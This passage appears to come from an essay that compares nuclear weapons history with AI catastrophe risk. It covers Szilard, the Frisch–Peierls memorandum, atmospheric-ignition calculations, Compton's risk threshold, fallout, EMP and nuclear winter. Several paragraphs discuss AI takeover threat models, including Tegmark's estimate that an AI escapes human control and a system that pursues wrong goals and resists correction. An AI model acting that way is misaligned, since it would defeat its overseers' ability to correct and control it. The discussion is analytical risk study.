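- **Easy destruction.** Small groups or individuals gain the means of mass destruction, as with the glass and metal bomb. The more damage one attack does, the less easy it needs to be. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, civilisation would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, it probably would not.
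- **Dangerous incentives for the powerful.** A technology rewards states for striking first. Cold War submarines reduced this danger because they could survive an attack and retaliate. Had they been easy to track, each side would have had more reason to attack before the other did.
- **Damage from many small actions.** Each person or company gains from doing something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one.
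- **Hidden accidents.** People use a technology in good faith without knowing that it will cause a catastrophe, as in the fear about strange matter.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The nuclear precedent supports that caution without proving that there is a black ball. By Bostrom's definition there have been no cases, so Laplace's rule for 24 technologies would give 1/26, or 3.8%, instead of the 7.7% it gives for one case. Survivorship bias cannot explain the lack of cases, because a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of people to record it.

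Invention is less inevitable than Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests. People who keep drawing from an urn with a fixed share of black balls will eventually draw one, but researchers choose what to work on, and Bostrom recommends that they develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

### How vulnerable is the world?

Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that we should ask how vulnerable the world is, not whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false, because the degree of vulnerability changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that by 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing destruction within plausible reach of smaller groups, at much lower cost.

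Nielsen is concerned about latent dangers, which the laws of physics, chemistry or biology already allow but people have not yet found. Nuclear fission was one until 1938. Deep scientific understanding tends to reveal such dangers along with benefits, as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Superintelligent AI, which would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, could find unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster. Defences would not automatically keep up, because many depend on laws, public institutions and cooperation across society. Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity, and thinks it very likely that superintelligence would find some.

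Faster research raises the chance of finding a danger within a given period, even though the number of dangers in nature stays the same. Suppose researchers working at today's pace would find a particular danger, on average, once in a thousand years. The chance of finding it within a century is about 10%. If research goes ten times faster, the chance rises to 63%, and people have far less time to prepare.

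This argument uses the nuclear precedent better than the claim that AI resembles a bomb does. It requires that more dangers like fission exist, that AI finds them much faster than people would, and that defences lag behind, but not that AI itself stores energy or explodes. The bomb is good evidence that nature contained one such danger, and the unexpectedly large Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows that experts can miss others. Neither can show how many are left, or how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence. Nielsen acknowledges that well-informed people have very different intuitions about this, and describes the essay's graphs of rising danger as aids to intuition rather than rigorous models.

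In an earlier talk, Nielsen said the best objection is that society has usually dealt with dangerous technologies as problems arose. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, for example, and institutions have coped with the early problems of thousands of other inventions. He expects this approach to work well in the short term but to become much harder to defend over the medium term, as dangerous capabilities become more powerful and easier to obtain. The objection is strongest for harms that build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and weaker for a pathogen that spreads around the world in weeks.

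### Doing without a precedent

Some people would leave nuclear weapons out of the estimate altogether. Growiec and Prettner write that there are no historical precedents, or even close analogies, from which to infer p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. They break it into four parts instead. Let p1 be the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period, p2 the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p3 the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 the chance that its goals are right at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change. Then:

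p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1-p3) × p4

Setting each of the formula's four parts to 50% gives a result of 19%. The formula shows where people disagree, but someone still has to choose the values, and the ones Growiec and Prettner use are their own illustrations. The published estimates they collect range from less than 0.01% to more than 95%, and giving up on precedents has not narrowed that range.

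They are right that the bomb can't supply these numbers, because no nuclear weapon has had goals of its own or taken control of a government. But their formula leaves out people's deliberate misuse of AI, for which nuclear history is a closer comparison. Their objection also concerns how likely a catastrophe is, so it does not restore the old argument that an unprecedented event must have a probability near zero.

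Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed attempts between 1943 and 1951 to place nuclear technology under international control. They describe this history as, to some extent, a sample of one. A single large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore advise readers to give less weight to the outcome and more to how people formed beliefs, responded to information and made decisions.

The advice applies to some parts of the worst case more than others. The size of the arsenals depended on the Cold War, and with different leaders or a different peace settlement there might have been hundreds of warheads instead of tens of thousands. But the energy released by splitting a uranium nucleus would have been the same under any government, and physicists could measure and calculate it without a sample of past technologies.

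## What physicists foresaw and calculated before the first explosion

In September 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium nuclei could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make atomic bombs possible. By March 1940 two other physicists had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Their figure was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. So people can sometimes foresee a jump in the worst case if they understand what would cause it. They can also rule one out, as physicists did when they calculated that a single bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire.

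### Szilard and the missing element

In 1932 Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a 1956 war. He treated it as fiction until the following autumn, when he read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus. Rutherford had said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

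This was more reasonable than it sounds. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that Rutherford was discussing experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at nuclei. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few collisions succeed, and the accelerator uses far more energy than those collisions release. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon.

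Neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do this. He first guessed beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that it could break apart and release energy, but the published mass for helium was wrong and beryllium is stable. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on particles made of two or four neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, and one of its main examples was a chain that would not have grown exponentially.

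Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements but found little support, in part because he was relatively unknown in nuclear physics, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, and asked to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. Otto Hahn discovered fission that month. Szilard cancelled his request in January.

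In 2015 Katja Grace examined this record in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. According to MIRI's *New report*, Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany. He had less success in acting on these predictions. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military to it. He persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases and several governments started weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

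After the news of fission, the chain reaction was no longer hard to think of. By Ord's account, Enrico Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. Scientists could have had the idea earlier if they had recognised fission, which Fermi's team had been causing in the laboratory since 1934, but the experts misread the crucial evidence for four years. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that nuclei might be splitting, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention.

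In early 1939, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction, and put the chance at 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers thought being conservative meant assuming that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety experts thought it meant assuming that progress would be faster. The physicists could at least settle their disagreement quickly. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in one afternoon.

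### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Most early work considered slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more easily. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained why a chain reaction that relied on them would not make a powerful bomb. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit another nucleus, so the uranium would blow itself apart after releasing only about as much energy as ordinary explosives. But in nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain the reaction, and each generation would last only a few billionths of a second.

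In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to continue. The smallest amount that can sustain it is the critical mass. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working at the University of Birmingham, estimated it in three steps:

1. A neutron travels an average distance of 1/(nσ) before it hits a nucleus, where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area of each nucleus. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives n = 3.8 × 10^22, and a cross-section of 10^-23 square centimetres. The distance is then 2.6 centimetres.
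2. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
3. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). Frisch and Peierls assumed too large a cross-section, which made their critical radius about four times too small. Since mass depends on the cube of the radius, their critical mass was about 77 times too small. Reed nonetheless judged their analysis "fundamentally sound" in an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024).

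The error did not change the important conclusion, that a bomber could carry the uranium needed for a bomb. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back into the uranium. No bomber of the time could have carried either amount, but one could easily carry 600 grams or 46 kilograms.

Frisch and Peierls also estimated how much energy the bomb would release before it flew apart:

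E = 0.2 × M × (r²/τ²) × (√(r/r0) - 1)

Here M is the mass of uranium, r is the radius of the sphere, r0 is the critical radius, and τ is the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. For a 4.7-kilogram sphere with twice the critical radius, they calculated an energy of 4 × 10^20 ergs, or roughly 10 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons, though it contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. They expected a cloud of radioactive material to kill everyone along a strip several miles long. As Reed notes, they also thought the only effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one, which anticipated Cold War deterrence.

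They and the British scientists who followed up their work were much less successful at predicting how hard uranium-235 would be to make. In 1941 the MAUD committee, which the British government set up in response to the memorandum, predicted a yield of 3.6 kilotons, about a quarter of the real figure. It estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much. Niels Bohr had overestimated the difficulty. In 1939 he said that nobody could build a bomb without turning the United States into a huge factory, but at its peak the project took about 0.4% of American output.

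### Whether AI has a comparable theory

Szilard, Frisch and Peierls foresaw the bomb by reasoning from what happens when a neutron hits a nucleus, so they also knew which measurements could prove them wrong. No one could have foreseen it by extending the trend in explosives. After centuries of improvement, the best chemical explosives of 1945 released only two or three times as much energy per kilogram as gunpowder.

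No theory of AI catastrophe has this kind of precision. Developers can use "scaling laws" to predict fairly well how much better a language model will get at predicting text if they train it with more data and computing power. But these laws are curves fitted to earlier models, and skill at predicting text is not a measure of danger. A physicist can calculate the radius at which a lump of uranium-235 will sustain a chain reaction, but there is no similar way to work out how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it.

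Today's arguments about AI catastrophe are closer to Szilard's patent than to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. They describe a mechanism, such as a system that pursues the wrong goals and is capable enough to resist correction, but whether it would work depends on properties of future systems that nobody can yet measure. A sensible physicist in 1934 could have dismissed Szilard's patent because it relied on imaginary particles, and would have been right about most of the details but wrong about the bomb. For many other speculative mechanisms, though, nobody has ever found the missing ingredient. Such an argument is a good reason to investigate whether the ingredient exists, but it cannot provide a date or a probability.

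### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a group led by Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether a fission bomb could set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller noticed that the heat might also start fusion in the surrounding air or water. If that reaction could sustain itself, a single test might burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer told his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

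Further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that this would not happen. The fullest surviving account is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, after the first three nuclear explosions. They reasoned that fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The main gain would come from nitrogen nuclei fusing, and the main loss from radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape.

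Where the physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every such reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy of the most dangerous reaction likely to be common. Even with these assumptions, they found that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Later measurements suggest that the true cross-section for fusion is at most half the one they used.

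They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". At a factor of 1, the reaction could sustain itself. The factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6. It reached that minimum only at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an exploding fission bomb.

A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to this temperature. The fast particles from each fusion would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a smaller hot region would lose too much of it. By the report's figures, heating a sphere of that radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice, at most 1% of the energy would do so. The Trinity device fissioned little more than a kilogram, so it fell short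 by a factor of about 100 million. If a much larger bomb did heat enough air, the electrons would pass energy to the light around them, which would cool the air further.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had considered. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

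Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked their answer. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people who wanted the bomb for their country had a reason to find it safe. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis and another group could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead. Germany may have handled the question worse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction in uranium could get out of control and never getting a final answer.

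### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the magazine *American Weekly*. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the bomb project if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Konopinski and colleagues gave physical reasons why the air would not burn, but they gave no probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But as far as Kent could find, Compton never publicly corrected Buck,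 so Kent infers that Compton did give the number and thought a risk of that size was borderline acceptable.

Three in a million looks high even as a threshold. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance that large of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent compares catastrophe risks with the standards governments apply to radiation hazards, and concludes that to be consistent with them, the risk should be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year.

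Bethe's objection concerns what the physics allows. If a bomb cannot produce the necessary conditions, the chance of ignition is effectively zero, however nervous anyone felt in 1942. But a scientist at the time also had to ask whether the calculation was right. The probability then has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

If the argument is sound, the chance of igniting the air is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from a possible mistake in the argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw and, if there is one, a 1-in-3,000 chance that the air would burn. The total risk is then about three in a million. Compton may have reasoned this way, although there is no evidence that he did. A safety factor of 1.6 does not help to estimate either probability, because it compares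 rates of energy loss and gain and does not measure how often physicists make mistakes.

Ord thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was, because Los Alamos scientists later badly misjudged how lithium-7 would behave in a thermonuclear bomb. That mistake is a fair reason to distrust a calculation that only one group has checked. It is a weaker reason to doubt the result, which would have held despite even large errors because the first bombs were so far from the conditions needed to ignite the atmosphere.

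### A "Compton constant" for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark and three students proposed in a paper that companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark's own estimate, the newspaper reported, was a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. (The article gives Compton's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the figure Kent reports.)

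The 90% comes from a simplified mathematical model of how well people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The model assumes that someone builds such a system, so the 90% is not a forecast of the overall chance that AI ends in disaster. Losing control also does not necessarily mean extinction, which is the subject of many surveys of AI risk.

The resemblance to the Los Alamos work is weaker than the name suggests. Konopinski and colleagues could use measured nuclear masses, known laws of radiation and upper limits on how often nuclei would fuse. They also knew that more fusion and less heat loss meant more danger, so they could deliberately overestimate the fusion and underestimate the heat loss. If the air would not burn under those assumptions, it would not burn under milder ones, so they could reach a conclusion without knowing the exact reaction rate.

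A model of human control over superintelligence has no such measured quantities to start from, because the systems do not exist. It relies on assumptions about how capabilities will translate into an advantage over the people in charge. Experts disagree about this, and changing the assumptions could greatly raise or lower the result. The 90% estimate is therefore conditional on the model, and reading it as a measured failure rate would overstate how much anyone knows.

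Tegmark's case for publishing a number would hold even if this one were wrong. Tegmark argues that companies should have to calculate the percentage because "we feel good about it" is not enough, and that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules. A stated number also gives critics something definite to dispute, which is how Kent was able to question Compton's threshold.

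Kent's main example dates from around 2000, when physicists assessed the strange-matter fear for a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York. Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a rapid catastrophe in ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million, and added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times their upper limit is 1, so their figure did not rule out a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Wit Busza and colleagues described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

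After Kent objected, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring language and stopped trying to define an acceptable level of risk. They also stressed that they found the theoretical arguments against a catastrophe compelling on their own. But Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new authorisation based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable risk limits well before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. If AI companies published their estimates without such a limit, they could still go ahead after critics corrected the arithmetic.

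## Effects of nuclear weapons discovered after deployment

The physicists who calculated how a nuclear bomb would explode, and concluded that it would not ignite the atmosphere, overlooked or underestimated several of its other effects. Scientists did not recognise until 1982–83 that smoke from burning cities could cause a famine, which may be the deadliest of these effects.

### Radiation sickness in 1945

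Frisch and Peierls had warned in 1940 that a bomb's radiation would kill people, but the planners of the attacks on Japan gave this little weight. They set the bombs to explode hundreds of metres up, which spreads the blast over a wide area and keeps the fireball from sucking up soil that would fall back as radioactive dust. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who helped prepare the bombs for delivery, recalled that the planners expected anyone close enough to receive a harmful dose of radiation to die from the blast first.

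Many people survived the blast behind walls that did little to stop gamma rays and neutrons. Radiation kills dividing cells in the bone marrow and gut, so people who had seemed unhurt began to bleed, lose their hair and die of infections over the following weeks. When Japanese broadcasts described these deaths, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, suspected propaganda. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that radiation sickness had caused 15 to 20% of the deaths. In Hiroshima, where about 140,000 people died within five months, that would be 21,000 to 28,000 people. Leukaemia among the survivors began to rise about two years after the bombings.

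The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded so high that little radioactive dust fell near the cities. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), an official history of a later test, dates the word "fallout" for such dust to 1948, when traces from a test in the Marshall Islands turned up 423 miles away.

### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, tested a thermonuclear design that used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, and that an aircraft could carry. The device weighed about 23,500 pounds, according to the Brookings Institution. Nielsen calls Bravo the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb. The United States had tested a 10.4-megaton thermonuclear device, Ivy Mike, in November 1952, but it was not a usable weapon because it weighed 80,000 pounds, filled a three-storey building and needed extreme cooling.

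About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected the lithium-7 to do nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split it too, which made more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

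The fallout forecast failed for a different reason, and the results of the Mike test contributed to the error. Scientists had accounted for only about 5% of Mike's radioactive debris. Some concluded that very large explosions throw most of their debris into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it stays until much of its radioactivity has decayed. One weather officer proposed relaxing the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands. The commanders kept the rule because nobody had proved the theory, and the forecasters added safety margins, such as counting 12 hours of fallout instead of 6. But the forecasters still assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide below the stratosphere.

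The top of Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across, covering roughly 44 times the area assumed in the forecast. The explosion swept up about 10 million tons of coral, and grains as large as half a millimetre fell out of the stratosphere within hours. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. Using the correct yield would not have corrected the forecast, because under the stratospheric theory a larger explosion should have sent even more of its debris high enough to stay safely aloft.

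Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders who received excessive doses. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) reports that the United States evacuated more than 230 people, 28 of them American military personnel, and that Rongelap became uninhabitable. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 80 miles from the test. All 23 crew members were exposed and one died several months later, according to the Nuclear Museum. Estimates of total deaths vary.

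By the end of 1954, analysts had overlaid a model of fallout from the Bravo test on a map of the northeastern United States. Nine years after Hiroshima, war planners had to consider that one bomb exploded at ground level could kill people in cities a hundred miles downwind.

### Starfish Prime and the high-altitude tests

*Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists 17 nuclear explosions that the United States and the Soviet Union set off at high altitude between 1958 and 1962. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted one of the main effects in October 1957, when he proposed that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from such an explosion and that the resulting radiation belt might destroy incoming missiles. Three small American tests in 1958, called Argus, confirmed the trapping and showed that the trapped electrons could damage spacecraft.

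The Starfish Prime test of 9 July 1962 detonated a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion was more than 800 times as powerful as each Argus explosion, and the radiation belt it created damaged several satellites. This danger was already known, but the satellites' owners had little protection against it.

The *electromagnetic pulse* was a greater surprise. Nuclear explosions had disturbed nearby electronics since the Trinity test, where experimenters had to shield their instruments. Around 1960 engineers began to worry that a nearby explosion might burn out the cables of the new Minuteman missiles. But Starfish Prime put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The first part of the pulse was also so short that physicists could not explain it until Conrad Longmire did in 1964.

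A nuclear bomb emits about 0.3% of its energy as gamma rays. Those that travel downwards hit air molecules about 30 kilometres above the ground and knock electrons out of them. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of all these electrons in the same direction, so together they act like the current in a giant radio antenna. They also move at about 94% of the speed of light, almost keeping up with the waves they emit, so the waves reach the ground bunched together. For the earliest part of the signal,

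observed time = (1 - v/c) × emission time

where v is the speed of the electrons and c is the speed of light. With v/c at 0.94, the signal arrives about 17 times faster than the electrons produced it. The pulse reaches tens of thousands of volts per metre in about ten billionths of a second. It covers everything within sight of the explosion, which from 400 kilometres up means a circle about 2,200 kilometres in radius. The pulse itself does not injure people, but a modern country that lost its power grid could lose its water, food distribution and hospitals as well.

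### Ozone loss

In the early 1970s, chemists were studying whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Their main concern was the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. A nuclear fireball makes the same gases by heating the air until nitrogen and oxygen combine, and a large one carries them into the stratosphere, where two reactions destroy ozone:

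NO + O3 → NO2 + O2

NO2 + O → NO + O2

The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide (NO), so one molecule can destroy many molecules of ozone. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would remove 30 to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere. Chemists noticed the danger only because of a debate about airliners, after bombs had been making nitrogen oxides for thirty years.

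The estimates later fell because both superpowers moved to smaller warheads, whose fireballs carry less of the gas into the stratosphere. They rose again when modellers included soot, which heats the stratosphere and speeds up ozone loss. A 2014 simulation of a war between India and Pakistan gave an ozone loss of 20 to 25%, and a 2025 simulation that added chlorine and bromine from burning cities gave about 40%. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures and calculates the effect on skin cancer.

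They found up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy more ozone, about 75% at the peak, but they calculated that it would cause up to 17,000 fewer skin cancer deaths, because smoke would block the ultraviolet radiation for the first few years. These numbers are small for a nuclear war, although nobody has yet worked out how the extra radiation would affect crops.

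### Nuclear winter

Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that a nuclear war would start huge forest fires and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. The next year Richard Turco and colleagues argued that burning cities would produce even more smoke, and gave the result its name, "nuclear winter". Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, describe how it would happen:

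1. Explosions over cities start fires, which may merge into firestorms that drive smoke high into the air.
2. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so the smoke keeps rising.
3. In the stratosphere there is no rain to wash the soot out, so it spreads around the world and stays for years.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, which becomes colder, darker and drier, and crops fail.

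*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) dates the discovery of nuclear winter to about four decades after nuclear weapons arrived. The few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have caused one, but the danger may have arisen soon afterwards. Robock and colleagues estimate that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities would send up 5 million tonnes of soot and cool the world by more than 1°C. The United States had 235 bombs in 1949. If the cities of that time would have burned as readily, a nuclear war could have disrupted the world's climate more than thirty years before anyone explained how.

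Early estimates of the cooling came down. Turco and colleagues had modelled a single column of air over the middle of a continent, which left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the effect would be closer to a "nuclear autumn". But computers of the time could simulate only short periods. In 2007 Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a full decade. In their simulation, the soot stayed up for years because the sun kept heating it. With 150 million tonnes of soot, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the northern hemisphere.

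Scientists still disagree about how much soot would get that high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group objected that the model assumed too little fuel in the burning area. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 supports part of the theory, since it kept rising after it reached the stratosphere and remained detectable for over a year. But the largest recent wildfires sent up only about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smaller war. They also burned forests, so we can learn little from them about how a modern city would burn.

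The estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people starts from 150 million tonnes of soot. The same model gives these results for smaller wars between India and Pakistan:

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
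| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case, hunger threatens between nine and eighteen times as many people as the explosions kill. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and keep half of their livestock feed for animals. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food and shared it equally between countries. How many people starve therefore depends on politics as well as climate, though such sharing is hard to imagine after a nuclear war.

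In 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the evidence. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every step, with some of the largest in how cities would burn and how people would respond. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll, and its assignment excluded fallout. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist, and that a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the war in the last row of the table. But halving the number of weapons would not necessarily halve the cooling, because adding smoke makes less difference once the smoke is thick enough.

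At the launch, the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This makes sense for most research, but the extreme cases matter most for tail risk. Even if someone gives the famine model only a 10% chance of being right about a war between the United States and Russia, and otherwise expects no famine, the expected toll is 360 million direct deaths plus a tenth of the model's 5.3 billion famine deaths. That comes to about 890 million, two and a half times the direct deaths alone.

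*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided after the review. The United Nations has set up its first scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the panel should report in 2027 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

### Were the surprises mostly bad?

The discoveries differ in how much people knew beforehand:

| Effect | Discovery | Years after first use in war | Earlier knowledge |
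|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation sickness | 1945 | Weeks | Known but underestimated |
| Lethal fallout over 100 miles away | 1954 | 9 | Known but underestimated |
| Extra yield from lithium-7 | 1954 | 9 | Designers assumed it was inert |
| Satellite damage from artificial belts | 1958–62 | 13–17 | Predicted in 1957 |
| Wide-area electromagnetic pulse | 1962 | 17 | Only local effects known |
| Ozone loss | 1970s | About 30 | Apparently not considered |
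| Nuclear winter from soot | 1982–83 | 37–38 | Cooling by dust considered and dismissed |

In the 1952 study that the last entry refers to, an Air Force officer and an astronomer asked whether particles thrown up by the upcoming Ivy Mike test could reflect enough sunlight to cool the Earth. They found no appreciable chance of it. Kunkle and Ristvet call the officer and astronomer's reports the first description of the nuclear winter theory. The two men were right about the test, but they studied debris from the explosion, whereas the later theory concerned soot from burning cities. Further tests on coral atolls could not have shown the effect of this soot because there were no cities there to burn.

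Other fears proved exaggerated. Scientists met in Chicago in September 1952 because they worried that the Mike test might cause an underwater landslide and send a tsunami across the Pacific. They judged the risk too small to justify major changes to the test, and no tsunami occurred. A military weather officer suggested that a large explosion might start a typhoon, but observers of the 1954 tests found little effect on the weather beyond some extra high cloud. The tsunami fear had some basis, however, as Kunkle and Ristvet report in a footnote that an 8.3-megaton airdrop in 1962 raised a wave that caused damage in Hawaii.

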